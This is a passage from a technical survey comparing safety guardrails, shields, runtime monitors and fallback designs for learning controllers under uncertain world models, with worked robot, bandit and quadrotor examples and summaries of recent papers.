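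The theorem doesn't help in choosing a less cautious α, because it guarantees nothing once α exceeds the prior weight of the true theory, which is 1/1,024 here. In a separate run without guardrails or explosions, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, but this high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate. A designer who tuned α on overall accuracy could therefore choose a guardrail that fails on the more dangerous arms.

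Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm.

### What later guardrails add

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that would also account for ambiguity in the safety goals. It would raise a warning if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the goals. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but adding interpretations can only make the guardrail stricter.

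Rejecting an action can also be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore compares the risk of a prediction with the risk of withholding it. Its guardrail withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. If that amount is 0.5, the guardrail withholds a prediction that would raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, which increases the log-odds by 0.70, but releases one that would raise it from 0.30 to 0.31, which increases them by only 0.05. The paper adds that systems that act need a conservative default, in effect a fallback, to replace a rejected action.

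Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much reward worst-case caution gives up and how much loss it prevents. Their agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The worst-case agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and acts on the less favourable possibility. The other agents in the table are Bayesian and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

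| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm 99 times in 100. The agent's expected reward over 100 steps is about 30, compared with 70 if it always chose the better arm. It also never learns that its caution is unnecessary, because it could only find out whether the world is safe by trying the arm it avoids.

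Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. The reported regrets imply that choosing the worse arm adds 0.4 regret per step in a safe world, while choosing the better arm adds 9.6 per step in a risky one. Always choosing the worse arm is therefore better on average if more than 4 percent of worlds are risky.

### A shield that loosens as data arrive

A shield should permit more behaviour as its set of plausible world models shrinks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a shield that learns alongside the agent it restricts. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and that these probabilities don't change. Every episode begins in the same state, so the agent can't sample dangerous states at will, unlike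 the agent in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments.

The program counts transitions while the agent learns. By default, it recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case within the intervals, the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose worst-case probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. The shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so the 0.95 is not a guarantee for the whole run.

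At first the shield has no data and every action looks unsafe, so it relies on this last rule. The first update changes the shield most. In three of the five test environments, rewards dropped after an update because it changed which actions the agent could choose, then recovered as the agent adjusted. After one or two updates, the normal rule applied most of the time in four environments, except with the widest intervals. The fifth needed more data because the agent had to avoid an aircraft that changed altitude at random.

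The cost of wide intervals is clearest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

| Shield in the gravity task | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, with fast-learning intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, with Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

Suilen and colleagues proposed the fast-learning intervals for changing worlds, and these intervals have no coverage guarantee. Even with them, the agent earned less than half of what it could have earned at about the same level of safety if it had known the true probabilities. With Hoeffding intervals, which do have a guarantee, it did worse than if it had collected nothing.

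More frequent updates did not generally help. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the reward in the gravity task from 12.92 to −2.32, although it raised the reward in another environment from about 58 to 79. An early shield based on little data can confine the agent to the first route that looks acceptable. The agent then gathers data only on that route, so the alternatives still look dangerous because it has not tried them.

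Brorholt and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does on 5 percent of steps. This led to better routes in two environments, but the random actions may be dangerous. A cautious shield also doesn't always produce a safe final policy. In the aircraft task, the policy trained with the cautious shield was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, against 5.2 percent for a shield that assumed the best case within its intervals. The cautious shield had kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route.

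### Asking a mentor

A person who already knows how to do the task can provide the missing data more safely than random exploration can. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that acts on the worst plausible world model and sometimes asks a mentor to act in its place. The agent takes world models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until they cover a chosen share of the total, such as 95 percent. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models, and this reward is the pessimistic value, Y.

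To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward X that the mentor would earn in that world. It asks if

X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Suppose Y is 0.3, X is 0.8 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then asks with probability 0.25. As the gap between X and Y closes, it asks less often.

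Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a copy of the true world model in which all reward stops for ever once E occurs. Until E happens, this copy predicts the same observations as the truth, so no data can count against it. If the agent keeps enough models, the copy stays in the set and gives every action that causes E a value of zero. The agent will then do something else or ask the mentor. The result is

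P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − s) / (c · w)

where s is the share of posterior weight covered by the set, w is the prior weight of the true model, and c is the prior weight of the copy divided by w. Nobody has to describe E in advance, although E must be simple enough to compute for the copy to be among the agent's models.

The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters. The same reasoning can keep the robot off a shortcut it has never used until the mentor has taken it. The set may also have to be extremely wide. With w at 0.01 and c at 0.001, reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a set that covers all but one ten-millionth of the posterior weight. Having the mentor act for a long period beforehand can raise w considerably.

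The performance results hold only in the limit, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the mentor's time the agent will need. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models. Still, Bengio and colleagues suggest such a mentor as a plausible way to make their guardrail less overcautious.

### Removing implausible worlds with shared parameters

Another way to reduce caution is to learn more from the data already collected. An interval MDP treats every transition probability as a separate unknown, but in many systems a few unknown quantities determine them all. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) use this dependence to rule out world models whose probabilities each fall within their intervals but can't all be true together.

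One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives its commands through two unreliable satellites. At each position, the probability of a successful transmission is a known weighted average of the satellites' unknown reliabilities. Suppose that, based on the data, the first satellite's reliability is between 0.85 and 0.90, and the probability of success at a position that uses both satellites equally is between 0.70 and 0.80. The second satellite's reliability must then be between 0.50 and 0.75. The same range applies to the probability of success at any position that uses only the second satellite, even if the rover has never been there.

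Together, these constraints define a region of possible parameter values. Because the parameters link different states, the resulting set isn't rectangular, and finding its exact worst case is hard. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use the region to compute a tighter interval for each distinct transition formula and then run the usual robust recursion.

The tests used 100,000 simulated runs per problem, with 99.9 percent confidence that the whole set was correct. The ordinary method already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The table shows what each method could certify about the policy that is best in the true model, for the smallest version of each of four problems. The first two rows are probabilities and the others are expected rewards.

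| Problem | Ordinary intervals | Intervals tightened by shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Parallel betting | 24 to 29.4 | 26.1 to 27.2 |

For the rover, a verifier with ordinary intervals could guarantee nothing, although the policy succeeds about half the time. With the tighter intervals, the verifier certifies a success probability of 0.488 from the same data, and total computing time rises only from 92 to 115 seconds. The method becomes slow when there are many distinct formulas, and the largest parallel betting problem, which has 185,209 formulas, exceeded the two-hour limit.

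The tightened set is still rectangular, so it can still contain impossible worlds, such as one where the drone faces a headwind in both directions. The designer's formulas must also be correct. If they are wrong, the region may be empty, which is a useful warning, but it may instead be small and leave out the truth.

### Alarms that interrupt harmless behaviour

Test-and-switch can also be too cautious, raising alarms in situations that were never dangerous. Some of these false alarms come from the safety margin. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly shrink the recovery region by the distance the state could move in one time step. The fallback then takes over in some states where the main controller could safely have continued.

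Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) describe a more troublesome case in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*. A neural network steered a simulated racing car along a series of waypoints, and a ModelPlex monitor checked each command against a proof that the car could still reach the next waypoint at a permitted speed. On an L-shaped track, the car stayed close to the centre line throughout, yet the monitor raised alarms at many points. Some came just after the car passed a waypoint, before the planner supplied the next one. Others came when the car was gently correcting a deviation and its steering didn't point at the waypoint. The verified model was too simple to include wheel slip or counter-steering, so it didn't cover these manoeuvres.

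Lin and colleagues concluded that, with the ModelPlex monitor alone, the fallback would often take over for small deviations. A more detailed model would have made the proof harder, so they instead added reachability analysis, which calculates every position the car could occupy in the near future, given the uncertainty about its state and controls. If none of these positions touches an obstacle or the edge of the track, the network keeps control even if the monitor flags a violation. Meanwhile, the program stores a nearby state that passes both checks, and the fallback steers towards it if the reachability check fails.

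On the L-shaped track, the reachability check raised no alarm, so the fallback did not intervene. On two other tracks, the car drove off the road when the network controlled it alone, but stayed on the road with the combined monitor.

In exchange, the combination gives a weaker guarantee. While the ModelPlex check fails, the car has proof of safety only for the next moments, and the method has to find its recovery states by sampling, which may not succeed. Carnegie Mellon University, where all four researchers worked, similarly describes the ModelPlex condition alone as over-conservative and reachability analysis alone as giving only short-term safety. Lin and colleagues don't report how many interventions the combination avoided or how much time it saved. They also assume that the model is accurate within its tolerance, so the experiment concerns needless alarms about commands, not about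 the world model.

Reachability analysis must also run while the car is moving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same choice for Simplex systems in general. Safe regions computed in advance suit small onboard computers but are conservative, while online analysis permits more behaviour but takes more computing time.

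### When the system never returns from its fallback

Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that once the fallback in the traditional Simplex design takes control, it never gives it back. Their own design can return control to the neural controller, and it retrains that controller when one of its commands causes a switch. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control once the system is safe and stable.

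Switching back once the robot is safe and stable works for a monitor that checks commands or states, but not for one that has rejected the world model. The robot at the kerb meets that condition, but the floor may be as slippery as before. It needs a new model with a new proof before it can resume its work.

A permanent stop gives up little useful behaviour if the nominal model is exactly right. With α at 0.01, the robot loses on average at most 1 percent of its planned crossings to false alarms, however long the run. Small errors in the model cause larger losses. Suppose the true slip rate is 0.04, so that the floor is safer than the designer assumed. A monitor that bets on this rate rejects the nominal model after about 4,100 crossings. A robot with 100,000 planned crossings then loses about 96 percent of them to a correct alarm about a harmless error.

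The designer can avoid this alarm by betting only on higher slip rates, or by testing a range of rates as Kurečka and colleagues do. But given enough time, a monitor that learns its bets will detect almost any fixed error that affects the observations, including errors too small to matter.

### Which architecture gives up more

In the robot example, both architectures can be held to the same limit on harm. If that limit is 0.05, a test-and-switch designer can stop the robot at its 50th slip, whatever the slip rate. On the normal floor, about half of all runs reach a 50th slip within 1,000 crossings, so α is about one half. The robot still makes 945 crossings on average, because most of these false alarms come late in the run. The set-wide designer with data from 1,000 earlier crossings permits only about 610 crossings.

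This assumes that a stop's only drawback is the loss of the remaining crossings. If someone has to fetch the robot each time, test-and-switch becomes the more conservative design once a stop is as bad as losing about 640 crossings. With 100,000 earlier crossings, the set-wide designer permits about 930, and that threshold falls below 30. A narrow set and a burdensome fallback therefore favour set-wide verification, and the opposite conditions favour test-and-switch.

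The set-wide designer in this comparison fixes the number of crossings in advance. A verifier that allowed policies with memory could also approve the rule about the 50th slip, because that rule is safe at every slip rate.

In a short run, a set-wide system gives up useful behaviour because it starts out knowing little, and it has no time to benefit from what it learns. In a long run, its set of plausible world models can shrink, provided that the permitted actions produce data that rules some of them out. This did not happen for the agent that always avoided the better arm. Test-and-switch with a permanent fallback becomes more conservative as the run gets longer, because an alarm is more likely and there is more work to lose.

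Nobody appears to have compared the two architectures on the same task, with the same data and limit on harm. Bengio and colleagues compare guardrails that all rely on theories about the bandit, and none of them monitors a nominal model and switches. Brorholt and colleagues compare shields, Schnitzer and colleagues compare sets, and Lin and colleagues compare monitors based on a single proof. A direct test would have to vary the true world, including some worlds outside the credal set, and measure both the harm and the work done. Without such a test, the break-even figures for the robot are only calculations for a very simple case.

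## Designs that combine a set of models with a test and a fallback

A designer can prove a controller safe for a moderately wide credal set, monitor whether the world lies outside that set, and switch to a fallback only if it does. The proof covers errors within the set, so the monitor only needs to catch larger errors, which are easier to detect.

Kurečka and colleagues point out that a single model learned from limited data is almost certainly wrong, so an alarm about it carries almost no information. They therefore test a whole set of models by betting against it. Their work doesn't cover what happens after an alarm, so the designer still has to add a fallback and a bound on harm.

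### The bound for a monitored credal set

Suppose the controller alone causes harm with probability at most H under every model in the set. Suppose also that the monitor raises a false alarm with probability at most α, and that after a false alarm the fallback causes harm with probability at most f.

If the true model M is in the set, the system behaves exactly like the verified controller until an alarm, and an alarm has probability at most α. So

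P(harm | M) ≤ H + αf

If M is outside the set, neither H nor α applies. As with plain test-and-switch, the designer has to find the worst model in a wider class:

D = the maximum, over all models M in the class but outside the set, of [P(harm before the alarm | M) + P(first harm after the alarm | M)]

The overall bound is the larger of H + αf and D. If the designer built the set from data with coverage error β, and the design meets the same limits whatever the data were, the probability of harm is at most

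H + αf + βD

Set-wide verification alone gives H + β, so the monitor and the fallback reduce the last term from β to βD.

For the crossing robot, the credal set from the 1,000 earlier crossings contains all slip rates up to 0.074 and has a β of 0.01. The monitor always bets on a slip rate of 0.1004, and each bet returns 1.36 times the stake after a slip and 0.971 times the stake after a clean crossing. This bet is fair at a slip rate of 0.074 and unfavourable at every lower rate, so it is fair against the whole set. With α at 0.01, the robot stops at its 101st slip at the latest, however the slips are spread over the 1,000 crossings.

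If waiting at the kerb is harmless, the probability of a collision is at most 0.074 on any floor in the set and at most 0.101 on any floor at all. The combined bound is 0.074 + 0.01 × 0.101, or about 0.075, compared with 0.084 for the set without a monitor. If somebody waxes the floor after data collection, β no longer applies, but the limit of 0.101 still holds. All these figures rest on the earlier assumption that a slip causes a collision with probability 0.001.

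### What a wider set does to detection

A wider set contains models closer to the true one, so each observation provides less evidence against the set. The table shows this effect for the robot. In each row, the monitor uses the bet that gives the lowest bound for an arbitrary floor.

| Highest slip rate in the set | Bound for floors in the set | Bound for any floor | Crossings to an alarm at a slip rate of 0.15 |
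|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.073 | about 130 |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.085 | about 160 |
| 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.101 | about 220 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.130 | about 440 |

In return, the robot stops less often. On a floor with a slip rate of 0.07, the monitor in the top row stops more than a third of robots before they finish, while the monitor for rates up to 0.074 stops at most one in 100. Whether fewer stops justify a bound of 0.101 instead of 0.073 depends on how much trouble a stopped robot causes. If H has to stay low, a wide set also restricts the controller from the first step.

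Testing a set of models partly solves the problem of the monitor losing wealth while the model is right. As long as the monitor's estimate lies in the set, its best bet leaves its wealth unchanged whatever the outcome. But earlier crossings still keep the estimate low after a late change. If the slip rate rises to 0.15 after 1,000 crossings with 50 slips, the estimate takes about another 316 crossings to exceed 0.074, and the monitor doesn't bet until then.

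### An epoch policy that tests the worst model

In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Shengbo Wang and Nian Si test only the worst model in the set. They aim for a high long-run average reward per step. They assume that one model in the set is true for the whole run, and they don't require the set to be rectangular.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes every day and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. In model A, the left route is open on 60 percent of days and the right route on 50 percent. In model B, the figures are 10 and 90 percent. A robot that knew the true model could average a reward of 0.6 per day in A and 0.9 in B. Model A is the worst model because its best achievable average is lower.

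Wang and Si prove that if some policy can learn to act well in every model, the most any policy can guarantee across the set is this lowest figure, here 0.6 per day. The learning policy achieves that guarantee. But it keeps exploring, so in model A its total reward falls increasingly behind what a steady 0.6 per day would give. For common algorithms, the shortfall can grow roughly with the square root of time. Always taking the left route avoids this loss in model A but earns only 0.1 per day in model B.

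Their policy combines the two approaches. It divides time into epochs, with epoch j lasting 2ʲ steps, and does the following in each:

1. It acts optimally for the worst model. The delivery robot takes the left route.
2. It tests that model with a mixture likelihood ratio. This is the wealth of a betting monitor that spreads its starting wealth over all possible transition probabilities.
3. It rejects the model if the ratio reaches 1/ρ, or if the model rules out what has just happened. Here ρ is the test's false-alarm level, set to 2^(−ζj) in epoch j, where ζ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses.
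4. After a rejection, it runs an ordinary online learning algorithm until the epoch ends.
5. It then discards the test result and returns to the first step, with an epoch twice as long and a stricter test.

With ζ at 2, the tenth epoch lasts 1,024 steps and has a false-alarm level of about one in a million.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem about the test limits false alarms. If the worst model is true, the probability that a test at level ρ ever rejects it is at most ρ, by Ville's inequality. The same theorem limits the delay. If the true model behaves differently in the states that the system would keep visiting under the worst model, then

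expected detection time ≤ K · (log(1/ρ) + 1)

where K depends on the two models and on how the monitor spreads its wealth, but not on ρ. In epoch j, log(1/ρ) is proportional to j, while the length of the epoch doubles each time. The delay therefore takes up a shrinking share of each epoch. In model B, the left route is open so much less often than expected that the best possible bet would need only about 25 of the 1,024 days in the tenth epoch. A monitor that has to learn its bet needs somewhat longer.

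False alarms also add little to the total expected loss. A false alarm in epoch j can waste at most the whole epoch, so the expected loss is at most 2ʲ · 2^(−ζj). With ζ = 2, this bound is 1/2 in the first epoch, 1/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to at most 1 over an unlimited run.

The main theorem turns this into a limit on the loss of reward. If the worst model is true, the expected total reward falls short of the guaranteed average by at most

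S · 2^ζ/(2^ζ − 1) + 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1)

at any time. S is the span, which measures how much more total reward the best starting state brings than the worst one. For the delivery robot S is 1, so with ζ at 2 it never falls more than 4/3 + 1, or about 2.3, expected deliveries behind 0.6 per day. With ζ at 5, the limit is 1.1.

For the other models in the set, the theorem shows only that the total reward eventually exceeds the guaranteed average by any given amount, and it doesn't limit the losses before then. In model B, the robot spends nearly all of the first 14 days on the wrong route, because the first three epochs are too short for the test to reject much. This delay grows in proportion to ζ, but a larger ζ also improves the limit on the loss in the worst model.

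The proof assumes that the worst model is unique. It also assumes either that every other model in the set looks different under the policy that is optimal for the worst one, or that this policy keeps visiting every state. Under the second condition, the robot can fail to notice that it is in a better world. For example, if the left route is open on 60 percent of days in both models and they differ only on the right route, the robot has no reason to reject model A and may keep earning 0.6 when 0.9 is available. The policy also takes the worst model as an input, and finding that model can be hard when the set isn't rectangular.

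### Why high average reward is not safety

Wang and Si assume that every model is weakly communicating. This means that there is a group of states in which the system can get from any state to any other, and that the system eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. The assumption excludes the example with two irreversible end states, and any model in which the system can crash permanently but could also have run forever without crashing. The delay before the test rejects and the exploration afterward are tolerable only because the system can recover from its mistakes.

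Even if the system can recover, rare disasters barely affect the average reward. A policy could cause one serious accident per epoch, or 20 in the first two million steps, and still reach the best possible long-run average, because each accident reduces the total reward by a limited amount and the number of steps grows much faster than the number of accidents. To bound the harm, a designer would have to replace the unrestricted learner with a verified fallback or restrict it with a shield, and the reward theorem might then no longer hold.

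### Worst-case reachability with an online check

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let any learning program control a robot as long as a worst-case calculation shows that a safe way out remains. They tested this design on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors.

Their model of vertical flight has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. The acceleration is the sum of thrust, gravity and a disturbance d, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The disturbance is an unknown function of the state. The credal set gives an interval of plausible disturbances for each state.

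A method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses these intervals to calculate a safety value V for each state. It treats the flight as a game in which the controller tries to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling, while the disturbance pushes it towards them. V is the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling during the game if both sides play optimally. The learning program may do anything while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the safety controller takes over and chooses the best action against the worst disturbance. As with the car whose brakes might be weak, wider intervals make the safety controller intervene earlier.

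To learn the intervals, the program fits a Gaussian process to the differences between the measured accelerations and those the model predicts. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of the estimate at every point. The interval at each state covers the disturbance with a chosen probability p, which was 0.95 in the flights. This probability applies to each state separately and depends on the prior, so it does not guarantee coverage of the whole set, as 1 − β does.

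Fisac and colleagues prove that the intervals only have to be right on one surface of states with equal V, between the current state and the edge of the safe set. The safety controller can then keep the quadrotor from crossing that surface and leaving the safe set, even if the intervals are wrong elsewhere.

Recalculating V takes seconds or minutes, so the system needs a faster check in between. Fisac and colleagues propose two versions:

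- The global check estimates the probability that at least one fence holds, given the latest measurements. If this falls to a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over while the probability of staying safe for ever is still at least that high.
- The local check estimates only the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in its interval. While this is above a threshold, the learning program may continue. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker: with at least that probability, the safety controller can keep V from falling at that moment.

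For example, suppose the interval at some state runs from −1 to 1, based on an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.51. New measurements move the estimate to 0.8. The probability that the disturbance is in the interval then drops from 0.95 to about 0.65. If the threshold were 0.8, this drop would trigger the safety controller.

The learning program regains control as soon as the confidence recovers. Setting p close to 1 gives wide intervals and a small, perhaps empty, safe set. A low p gives the program more freedom at first but leads to more interventions later. If the threshold is close to p, small deviations trigger the safety controller, and if it is low, the disturbance is more likely to leave its interval before that controller takes over. Over a whole flight, neither check limits the probability of a false alarm, and the local check doesn't limit the probability of a crash.

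### The flights

The global check was too slow for real-time use, partly because the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 states at once. Fisac and colleagues therefore used only the local check in their flight tests.

In one flight, the quadrotor started with a disturbance interval of ±1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. After 10 seconds it used its first measurements to calculate a new safe set, which was too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the limits of their intervals, and the check intervened several times, keeping the quadrotor away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and after that the check no longer needed to intervene. The quadrotor stayed inside the program's final safe set for the whole flight, even before the program had calculated it.

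Another experiment tested an unforeseen change. A lighter quadrotor flew up and down with a fixed interval of ±2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that blew at the quadrotor, most strongly near the floor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the worst-case safety controller was active. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of that region for the rest of the flight.

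This is direct evidence that a worst-case proof can fail outside its set and that a test can prevent the damage. However, the published comparison covers only one flight with the check and one without, under a single kind of disturbance. The fan also suited the fallback because its airflow was strongest near the floor, so climbing returned the quadrotor to where its intervals were right. A gust that filled the whole room could have invalidated every safety boundary at once, and the safety controller would still have relied on the wrong intervals.

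### Later work

Fisac and colleagues note that their calculations scale poorly with the number of state variables. One remedy is to calculate safe sets in advance for many conditions and look up the right one in flight. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) does this for changes that a few parameters can describe. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one safety function for a car. Its inputs are the friction of the road, the size of the disturbances and the shape of the track boundary. They used it on a full-scale vehicle near its handling limit, and lap times varied by only 3.1 percent across three versions. On a slippery road, such a function is still useful only if it is given the correct friction value.

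*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) deals with wind that differs from place to place, which a drone flying through it experiences as a disturbance that changes over time. If the wind's effect changes by at most 0.5 metres per second squared per metre and the drone flies at up to 4 metres per second, the disturbance can grow by at most 2 metres per second squared every second. The safety function assumes that the disturbance keeps growing at this maximum rate. The method did better than earlier ones in simulations and on a real quadcopter, but it requires a known maximum disturbance, a known limit on how fast the disturbance varies in space, and a fallback region that is safe even under the maximum disturbance.

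Other researchers have applied the idea to learned world models, in which a neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it will change. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the worst-case game to such a model, with a set of disturbances calibrated from data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard that the robot must avoid, like an obstacle. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the switching threshold according to the errors they observe in the filter's safety predictions. They describe the result as a soft guarantee, because it limits only the long-run rate of such errors.

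Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how these signals can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty score, which measures disagreement between several trained predictors, stayed low because the predictors were all wrong in the same way. Huriot and colleagues' signal also responded too weakly, because it compares the safety function with a target that comes from the same wrong model. With each filter, the car hit an obstacle.

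Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. Recent distances determine the radius of a set around each new prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that set. When the car entered the slippery zone, the distances increased, the set grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Their theorem limits how often the actual error exceeds the radius. With plausible settings, the limit could be 170 steps in a run of 1,000, and it holds only with a chosen probability and if the run resembles the calibration runs. This guarantee about the set doesn't bound harm, because those 170 steps could be the ones just before a collision.

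### How the designs differ

| | Monitored credal set | Epoch policy | Reachability with an online check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test examines | The whole set | The worst model in the set | The disturbance interval at or near the current state |
| What the test protects | The bound on harm | The average reward | The safe set |
| What the fallback does | Follows a plan proved safe for a wider class | Learns without safety restrictions | Takes the safest action under the old intervals |
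| Return to normal operation | After a new proof | At the start of the next epoch | When confidence recovers |
| What remains untested | That the wider class contains the truth | That the set contains the truth and mistakes are reversible | That at least one fence still holds |

For the monitored credal set and the online check, a rejection is a warning that the safety proof may not apply. For the epoch policy, it is usually good news, because if the set contains the true model and the worst model is wrong, a higher average reward is available.

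Automatically returning to normal operation can increase the harm from a dangerous error. Suppose the crossing robot used the epoch schedule with ζ at 2, tested the nominal slip rate with the best possible bet, and waited at the kerb after each alarm until the next epoch. On a floor with a slip rate of 0.15, it would have to detect the same problem again in every epoch, with a stricter test each time. Over 20 epochs, it would make about 3,800 crossings and have an expected 0.58 collisions, compared with about 66 crossings and an expected 0.01 collisions for the earlier robot that stops for good.

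The quadrotor could return to normal control more safely because the problem occurred only near the fan. It moved to a place where the measurements agreed with the intervals again, and when its path later led back towards the fan, the check triggered the fallback again. A robot on a uniformly slippery floor could not recover this way, because the floor would be just as slippery wherever it moved.
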